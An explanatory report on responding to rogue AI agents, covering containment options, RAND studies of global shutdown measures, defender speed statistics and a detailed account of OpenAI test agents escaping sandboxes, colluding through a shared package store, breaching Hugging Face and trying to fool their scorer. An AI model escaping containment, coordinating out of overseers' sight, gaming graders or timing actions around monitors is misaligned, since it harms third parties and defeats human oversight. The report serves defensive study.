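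By the end of November, no self-sustaining system was publicly known, let alone 100,000. But the scenario did anticipate some of the year's events. Open-weight models copied themselves in tests, and criminals built agents to make money on stolen hardware. The scenario's definition of "rogue" is also broad, and includes agents that nobody can control even if they still follow a person's instructions. A working version of the Symantec agent might qualify, although it would not count as a lasting escape from a developer.

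The forecast required the population to grow from one copy to 100,000 in five months, which means doubling every nine days with no setbacks. At 20 to 100 copies per eight-chip server, 100,000 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 would also occupy 8,000 to 40,000 H100s. Someone would be paying for those chips, or their owners would notice that they had lost the use of them. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against a population of that size running a large model. It is much weaker evidence against a few hundred copies of a small model on home computers, whose owners may never check.

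### From stopping one job to cutting a network

Responders can usually begin with a narrow measure and widen it if the activity continues. The narrowest is to stop the running program. An administrator can do this in seconds with little harm to anyone else, but has to know which program to stop. In July, OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until days after the agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended. Stopping the program also does not invalidate any passwords the agent has stolen or remove any copies it has made of itself elsewhere.

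Suspending an account stops everything that runs under it, including jobs that the responders haven't found. If the agent is using a stolen account, the real customer loses service too, so a hospital's appointment system might go offline along with the agent. Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage, but it cuts off the agent's access only if the agent hasn't created other keys.

In a provider-wide search, a cloud provider checks every customer's account for the same agent. This can remove many copies at once, but false alarms are a serious problem when the agent is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and the agent is using 100 of them. A search that detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 90 of the agent's accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Staff would have to examine more than 100 accounts for each real case they caught,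 or the provider would have to suspend thousands of innocent customers. The search also covers only the provider's own cloud, so an agent with copies at three companies would survive unless all three cooperated.

Responders can cut network links around one machine, a company, a data centre or a region. This stops new copies from leaving and separates implants from a remote model. It does not stop a model already running inside the isolated area, and it disconnects everyone else who uses those links. Cutting the power is a more certain way to stop a model in a data centre that responders can't search, but it also stops every customer's work.

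Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that responders should choose measures according to whether the system is working against them. If interacting AI systems get out of control by accident, for example by using up a shared resource faster than people can intervene, automatic circuit breakers can interrupt them, like those that stock exchanges already use to halt trading. If an AI system resists, responders should escalate, with officials authorising each step. Responders would first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and deny the system compute, and in the worst case switch off power and factories.

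In both cases, Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralisation, which means eliminating the threat before normal service returns. If the threat is only contained, dormant copies could restart as soon as someone restores the network. Companies under pressure to reopen may assume the threat is gone because they see no activity. The framework leaves out detection and verification, both of which responders would need to tell whether they were facing an accident or an adversary.

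### Measures with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. The paper examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

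The most destructive way to deprive an autonomous system of compute is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear weapons exploding far above the ground would induce damaging voltages in electronics below. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field tenfold, and many devices have some protection against surges. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed.

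Coverage is another obstacle, because one explosion produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, and reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Even without retaliation, the pulses would destroy equipment that people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and where responders know which sites to target, cutting power to those sites would do less harm.

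The aim of a global Internet shutdown would be to stop copies of an AI system from spreading and coordinating. One approach is to disable the system that tells networks where to send traffic, but this would require control over most of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Another is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have headquarters in the United States, so this is more feasible than the first approach. But stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and the AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

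Physically disconnecting the Internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. These links would be able to carry an agent's commands, but copying a large model over them could be very slow. Sending a 500 GB file at 1 megabit per second takes 46 days. A partial shutdown would therefore slow the spread of large models much more than it would disrupt copies already in place.

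Shutting down the Internet would cause immediate harm, because payments, emergency services, industrial systems and the military all depend on it. It would also leave existing copies of the AI system running, and responders would have to find and remove them without the network themselves.

The remaining option is specialised tool AI, which Vermeer considers relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the rogue system. Both would damage less infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown. But digital vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners, and a hunter might need so much independence to defeat its target that people could lose control of it too. The hunter's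 best advantage would be hardware, because responders could give it whole data centres while the rogue system might have to fight for each machine.

None of the three can be relied on in an emergency. Vermeer recommends more research, plans agreed with other countries before a crisis, and above all prevention. The study starts after containment has failed, so it does not show that ordinary containment is hopeless. In all the incidents of 2026 described earlier, responders could still stop the activity with much narrower measures.

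### Finding out who is responsible

A government has to decide what it is dealing with before it chooses any of the wider measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, they did not know who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

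The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was the cause, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered the two responses incompatible, so wrongly accusing China could lose them the partner they needed most while the agents kept spreading.

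The exercise can't show how often officials would make that mistake. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former government officials, and the organisers supplied the correct answer after a week. A real investigation might take longer or go wrong. November's outages, for example, led officials to talk about superintelligence, although the causes were ordinary faults.

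The harm done by a week of uncertainty depends on the growth rate. With no removals, a population that gains 50% a month grows by about 10% in a week, while one that doubles every three days grows fivefold. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down such machines on a large scale and would need help from the companies that make and operate them.

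## How fast human responders work with conventional tools

Most intrusions are handled without a government's involvement. The victim's own staff must find and stop the intruder, sometimes with help from a security company. Their work has seven steps: noticing suspicious activity, triage (deciding which alerts to look at first), investigating what the intruder has reached, deciding how to respond, containing the intrusion, patching the flaw that let the intruder in, and restoring normal service. These steps often overlap. For example, a team may disconnect one laptop within minutes but spend weeks investigating the rest of the network.

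### What makes each step slow

| Step | What mostly sets its length | Effect of more staff | Effect of conventional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether machines keep logs and anyone watches them | Large at night and weekends | Large, on machines that have it |
| Triage | Alerts per analyst | Nearly proportional | Filters out false alarms, but also some real ones |
| Investigate | Machines involved and records that survive | Moderate, because one finding leads to the next | Large if it keeps all logs in one place |
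| Decide | Who has authority and what a shutdown would cost | Small, and more people to consult can cause delay | Small, unless managers approve rules in advance |
| Contain | Finding every affected machine and account | Moderate | Large, often seconds per machine |
| Patch | Testing, maintenance windows and forgotten machines | Moderate | Large for machines on the company's list |
| Restore | The state of the backups | Moderate | Large if the backups survive |

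Defenders usually take days to notice an intruder. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median dwell time, from entry to detection, was three days. It was two days for customers who paid Sophos to monitor their networks and five for organisations that called in its incident-response team.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier, for cases that Google's incident-response business Mandiant investigated in 2025. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on routers and similar devices that lack standard monitoring. The difference from Sophos's figure probably comes from the two firms' customers. In Sophos's data, 84% of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, whereas Mandiant investigated many espionage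 cases, which had a median of 122 days.

A short dwell time does not always mean good detection. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and the ransom note reveals the intrusion, so dwell time also falls when criminals strike sooner. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the first evidence of the intrusion came from outside the victim's organisation.

Extra staff help most outside local working hours, when criminals launched 88% of the ransomware in Sophos's cases. Sophos defines working hours as 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday. Those hours make up 30% of the week, so 70% of attacks launched at random times would fall outside them. An AI agent running around the clock would get much of the advantage of attacking when fewer defenders are working, without any planning.

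Investigators depend on logs of what the intruder did, and adding analysts can't recover logs that weren't kept. Some firewalls in Sophos's cases kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Kutscher describes an espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days.

Decisions can take far longer than the technical work they authorise. In one of Sophos's cases, an attacker used phishing emails to steal employees' passwords and login sessions. An administrator can cancel a session in seconds, but the company had other priorities and put off resetting the stolen credentials. Nearly a week later, the attacker still had a valid session and sent another wave of emails from a real employee's account. The attack eventually affected more than a fifth of the company's employees.

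Restoration depends on backups, but Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete them and disable the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, so the victim has to pay the ransom or rebuild. Rebuilding can wait until after containment, but it occupies staff who may be needed for the next incident.

### How fast intruders move

Published attack times mostly describe people using ordinary hacking tools. The only attacker use of generative AI that Sophos confirmed in the year's casework was a fake video. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

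Human intruders got faster. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time, from first access to the first move to another machine, was 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Intruders often target Active Directory next, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, because taking it over can give them control of the whole network. Sophos found that the median time to the first attempt was 3.4 hours. Its previous report put it at 11 hours, according to SecurityBrief UK.

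| Event | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move to another machine (average) | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First attempt on Active Directory (median) | 11 hours | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Data theft | About 3 days | 79 hours | Sophos |
| Detection (median) | 11 days | 14 days | Kutscher |

Attackers did not steal data any faster, but they typically did so only 1.9 hours before victims detected the attack. In some cases, the theft itself may have set off the alert.

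AI agents may already be faster than these intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's undefended Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. At that pace, an agent would finish before the typical victim in Sophos's data noticed anything.

### Patches that arrive too late

Installing a patch may take minutes, but a company first has to find every affected machine, test that the patch doesn't break anything, and wait for a time when the system can go offline. Verizon's annual breach study found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers already use them. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws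 in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

Whether faster patching would stop an attack depends on the flaw. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means attackers on average start using it a week before a patch exists. In the 52 cases where Sophos could identify the flaw, however, the median attack came 322 days after the vendor published a patch or warning. The samples differ, and a single flaw in SonicWall's software accounted for two-thirds of Sophos's cases. But for the mostly small organisations Sophos serves, patching within a month would have prevented many of these break-ins.

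Patching also does nothing against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Stolen or guessed credentials and similar identity failures started 67% of Sophos's cases, while software flaws started 16%. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), flaws started 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. Verizon's researchers blame this more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The data predate the release of Claude Mythos, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, so AI may play a larger part now.

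### The race between attack and response

A simple model shows how much attack speed matters. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that an attack takes 96 hours on average, about the time from entry to ransomware in older industry figures, and that responders take 24 hours on average to contain it. Suppose also that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long the work has already taken. Then:

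chance that the attacker finishes first = mean response time ÷ (mean attack time + mean response time)

The attacker wins 24 ÷ (96 + 24), or 20% of the time. If the attack becomes ten times as fast, its average falls to 9.6 hours and the attacker wins 71% of the time. If only half the attack speeds up, because the attacker spends the rest waiting for network scans or for an employee to open an email, the average falls to 52.8 hours and the attacker wins 31% of the time.

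The steps that software doesn't speed up limit responders in the same way. Software that makes half of the response ten times as fast cuts the average response time from 24 hours to 13.2. Against the fastest attack, this lowers the attacker's chance of success from 71% to 58%. To bring it back to 20%, responders would have to do everything ten times as fast, including getting permission to take a server offline.

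The attacker's chance of winning depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives that chance when responders take 24 hours on average once they start.

| Assumption | Attack averages 96 hours | Attack averages 9.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential times, both sides start together | 20% | 71% |
| The attack always takes exactly its average time | 2% | 67% |
| Exponential times, responders start two days late | 51% | Over 99% |

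An exponential distribution makes very short attacks common. With an average of 96 hours, 22% of attacks finish within a day. A real intruder has to complete certain steps and may rarely finish that quickly. If so, the 20% figure is too high.

Responders can't begin until they notice the attack, so assuming that both sides start together overstates the responders' chances. The median dwell time for Sophos's monitored customers is two days. With that delay and a 96-hour attack, the attacker wins 51% of the time. Halving the delay lowers that to 38%, while halving the containment time lowers it only to 46%.

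The model also treats the two times as independent, but a faster attack may set off more alarms and bring responders in sooner. Sophos suggests that pressure to move quickly may make attackers noisier. Assuming a single finishing point is another simplification, since an intruder who loses access after 20 hours may already have copied a database.

### Too many incidents at once

Suppose a team that wins most single races receives 25 incidents a day and closes 20. Its backlog grows by five a day, so after 30 days it has 150 open incidents, or seven and a half days' work. If the team takes incidents in order of arrival, a new one waits that long before anyone starts on it. In the race with a 96-hour attack, this wait raises the attacker's chance of winning from 20% to 88%.

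Generating five extra incidents a day takes little hardware. If each attack lasts four days, 20 copies of Kimi K2.6 on one eight-H100 server can together start five a day. Hiring more analysts would take the company months, while an attacker with spare chips can start another copy in minutes.

Delays also grow before the team reaches its limit, because incidents don't arrive at a steady rate. For a team that works through one incident at a time, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times, a standard queueing formula gives:

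average days from arrival to closure = 1 ÷ (incidents the team can close per day − incidents it receives per day)

A team that can close 20 incidents a day takes 4.8 hours on average to respond when it receives 15 a day, and 24 hours, five times as long, when it receives 19.

Real teams can close many incidents at once by cancelling a stolen key or blocking a control server, which copies of one agent may share. They also reduce the damage by dealing with the most serious incidents first, but this works only if analysts can tell early which incidents are serious. Kutscher reports that the median time criminals who specialise in breaking in take to pass their access to another group is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. He advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent because a larger attack may follow. Following that advice makes it harder for an overloaded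 team to put any alert aside.

Programmes that collect reports of software flaws have already received more reports than people could keep up with checking. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the backlog forced the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to close their programmes. Checking a report is different from stopping an intruder, but in both kinds of work the number of cases can grow much faster than the number of people able to assess them.

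The best measurements of a growing backlog come from patching. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's study. In 2025, organisations closed more of the flaws on CISA's list than ever before, and their median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. This is shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each affected system separately while Verizon waits until the organisation has fixed them all. Over four years, however, the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million.

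Fixing flaws early did not solve the problem either. In 2025, organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching that relies on human triage and approval. Abbasi concludes that only automation, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The evidence is stronger for an overload than for a fixed limit, because organisations had been getting faster until 2024, when 27% of cases were still open after 28 days. That share rose to 35% only as the workload jumped.

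### Organisations that are slow to adopt security measures

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many organisations have escaped the consequences of responding slowly because attackers rarely targeted them. These "trailing-edge organizations", as the paper calls them, rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

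Neglecting security can make financial sense as long as attacks require skilled people. An attack is worth launching if the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 5% chance of success. The expected return is $1,000, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a skilled attacker's time but more than the $85 cost of a run with Opus 4.6. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people attack and removes clues, such as working hours and reused code, that help investigators identify attackers.

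AI also shortens the time a company has to install a patch, because it helps attackers work out the flaw from the patch. In a test by one of the two authors, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced working attacks on several serious flaws within hours, using only the published descriptions and the history of changes to the code. Attackers may therefore need less than a day, while companies can take months to install a patch. The WannaCry ransomware infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, even though Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier.

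Large companies can be slow too. In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax received a government warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, software it used for web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took about 11 weeks to notice the breach. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of equipment, but Equifax had not followed these recommendations.

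Organisations that wait for an attack before spending more on security may be unable to catch up. Modernising old systems takes months or years, and if many companies are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few security specialists. Much of the harm also falls on customers whose data the attackers steal, so even a company that weighs its own risks correctly may spend too little on security.

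The delay in fixing a software flaw usually comes after the vendor has written the fix, when each customer has to install it on a network unlike anyone else's. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says that vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its deadline of 90 days or a short extension. People often argue that AI will help defenders as well. Murphy and Stone agree that it could help software companies find and fix flaws, which would not shorten this delay, and that it might have found Equifax's forgotten application.

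Sophos's cases give this argument mixed support. More than half of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer, which suggests that being small was already poor protection, though a security company with mostly small customers would see many attacks on small firms whatever the overall risk. Sophos also saw almost no confirmed use of AI by attackers up to October 2025. The opportunistic agent that Symantec caught in 2026 fits the prediction better, although Symantec recorded no successful attack.

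Murphy and Stone recommend that each company give one senior person the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, to override other business priorities. They also recommend that companies measure how long patches take to reach every machine, keep a complete list of their equipment and software, check suppliers' security records before buying, and use AI tools to review their own code. Clear authority may do the most to speed up the response. Equifax had the audit and the warning, but two executives shared responsibility for its systems and their departments communicated badly.

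Murphy and Stone propose that governments let people sue companies that lose their data through poor security, with minimum standards set in law. They also suggest subsidising or providing security services for small organisations and funding defensive technology that customers can use with little effort. They concede that the threat of a lawsuit may not change what small firms do. A clinic without a security specialist would probably benefit more from direct help.

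### Defences that act without a person

Responders don't have to match an agent's speed if a defence works without them. Sophos concludes that prevention still gets better results than detection and takes less effort. For example, it recommends blocking the programming language Python on machines that don't need it, because Impacket, the attack toolkit Sophos saw most often, cannot run without Python.

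Prevention improves the team's odds in the race and shrinks its backlog. If preventive measures stop 80% of intrusions at the point of entry, the attacker's chance of winning the fast race falls from 71% to 14%, and the team's incidents fall from 25 a day to five. Unless the defences that stop one copy also stop the others, an attacker with ten times as many copies could raise that number to 50 a day, more than twice what the team can handle.

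Automatic isolation deals with intruders who get past these measures. Software can disconnect a machine or suspend an account when it detects certain behaviour, under rules that managers approved in advance. SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* recommends revoking access in this way whenever an account behaves irregularly. If the software catches half of all attacks immediately, the attacker's chance falls from 71% to 36%, even if people respond no faster to the rest.

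False alarms limit where a company can use automatic isolation. If a rule wrongly isolates one machine in 1,000 each day, a company with 2,000 machines loses two a day. That may be acceptable for office laptops but not for equipment that monitors hospital patients. If managers exempt such equipment, its protection still depends on how fast people respond. An intruder could also set off the rule on purpose to shut down working systems.

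Isolation software also can't protect machines that don't have it. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases, and many routers and other network devices can't run the software. Kutscher therefore recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main account system, in storage that nobody can alter. An intruder who takes over the network then can't easily destroy the backups, even if the responders are slow.

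People still have to set up these defences, but they can do so before an attack. In 59% of Sophos's cases, the organisation had not fully set up multifactor authentication, which includes two-factor authentication. Some believed they had switched it on.

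## What changes when responders have AI and compute of their own

Responders with chips and a capable model can read evidence much faster than a human team. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems over a weekend. Both sides had AI and ample hardware, and three organisations published detailed accounts of the attack.

### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block cyber attacks in its public products. Some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

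The agents found one another through a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared. An agent could leave a message there by creating a folder with the text as its name. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

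The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. From there they used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and, later, run the agents' commands.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
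| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the package store, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | Monitoring software alerts OpenAI's responders, who trace the activity to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have had administrator access to the package store and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt store |
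| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns secret data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face has recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
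| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring software alerts OpenAI to an intrusion into its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent the first two days preparing and about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to contain material from ExploitGym and a similar test.

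OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest was an alert on 27 June. The software worked and the responders traced the activity to the right test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it because they saw no need, and more compute would not have changed that decision.

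OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until the two companies compared their findings. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the incident. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

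For a week after the attack, Hugging Face did not know who had carried it out. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Blaming the wrong country was also a danger in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

### Whose hardware the agents used

The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. The agents sent commands through Modal's cloud and ran some of them on Hugging Face's servers, but there is no sign that they installed a model on either. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

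OpenAI has not said how many chips the agents used, and it removed their token budgets from the independent report. Based on the earlier figures for Kimi K2.6, of 20 to 100 copies per eight-chip server, running 1,200 agents at once would take roughly 100 to 480 H100s. OpenAI's models may be larger, which would raise the number, but not all 1,200 agents were active at the same time. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents in total. Running 20,000 at once would take 1,600 to 8,000 H100s on the same assumptions.

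OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, which made the problem worse. Agents were also more likely to join when their tasks were difficult. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved.

The number of copies mattered too. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within half a day. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. An agent working alone could not have run such an experiment and then used the result.

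The attack shrank before Hugging Face shut it out. Many agents stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack lost most of its agents and activity fell sharply, but the few that remained were enough to continue it. They connected to Hugging Face's private network that night and copied source code early the next morning.

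### What it took to stop them

OpenAI controlled the machines, so it could stop the agents once it knew what to look for. On 19 July, its responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring software, and took full control of a host machine.

Early on 20 July, responders stopped six sets of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym, cut its research sandboxes off from the internet, and rebuilt the compromised systems. It reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

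Responders also had to find what the stopped agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had saved in the package store.

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor what its agents write as they reason and act. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 11 July, an agent shared stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after the first secret data came back. A response that took the full hour would have been too late to prevent that, but in time to prevent the first command on Hugging Face's servers, which came 11 hours later.

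OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim relies on hindsight because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack. The pause rule may matter more than the earlier warning, since responders already had a warning on 27 June. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

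### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face got its first sign of the intrusion from AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from routine noise, and several related signals pointed to a compromise. But the company did not respond quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the alerts were not rated severe enough, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

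The larger gain came in the investigation. Hugging Face ran AI agents over the log of the attackers' actions to rebuild the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The volume alone makes that plausible. At one minute per action, one analyst would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read 17,600 actions once. Ten analysts could do it in about four working days, but each would see only part of the attack.

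Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' paid services, but the safeguards blocked its requests. The evidence contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting them from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's, and noze names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a quantised version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped the team decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. The evidence, which included working credentials, never left the company.

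This kind of analysis needs little hardware by the standards of AI companies. Callahan, writing for Forkast, gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 372 GB, so one server with eight H100s can hold them with 268 GB left for working memory. Renting that server costs $576 a day at the price assumed earlier. Skilled staff may be harder to find than the hardware. Hugging Face hosts AI models as its business, but a hospital would struggle to set up a model during an attack.

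A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough for defenders with less hardware. Such a model could handle the volume. If each action averaged 500 tokens, the whole log would come to 8.8 million tokens, and a gaming graphics card could process it in under two hours at the speed estimated earlier. The disclosure includes no comparison with smaller models, so it does not show whether a model of this size would analyze the log correctly.

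The estimate that AI saved days is also Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face did not have a human team do the same work for comparison or report how many mistakes the AI made, so the case is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The faster analysis also did not stop the attack. Hugging Face recovered much of the evidence from the agents' outside base while shutting them out, then used that evidence to reconstruct what they had done.

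Hugging Face could not establish from the logs why the agents had attacked. It inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That reasoning was on OpenAI's servers, so Hugging Face could not have reached it with any amount of compute.

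The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. An intruder who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have done far more harm with the same access. Hugging Face's small losses are therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted responders can contain a destructive attack.

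### Speed and accuracy in the second investigation

Wijk and colleagues had much more to read. Many of their 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the set contained 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person about 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI eventually let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to read everything once in under seven minutes.

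The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and used about $400,000 of free credits, enough to rent the eight-H100 server for nearly two years. They say such an investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

But the AI agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis in total, and the investigators could check only part of it. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. This is a judgement, since neither side's error rate was measured, but it is a reason to have people check important findings before acting on them.

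GPT-5.6 Sol was also investigating copies of itself, since it had powered about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively submitted malicious code to Hugging Face. The investigators found no outright lies but could not rule them out. Using a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did, reduces this risk but doesn't make the model more accurate.

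### Work that scales with compute and work that waits for people

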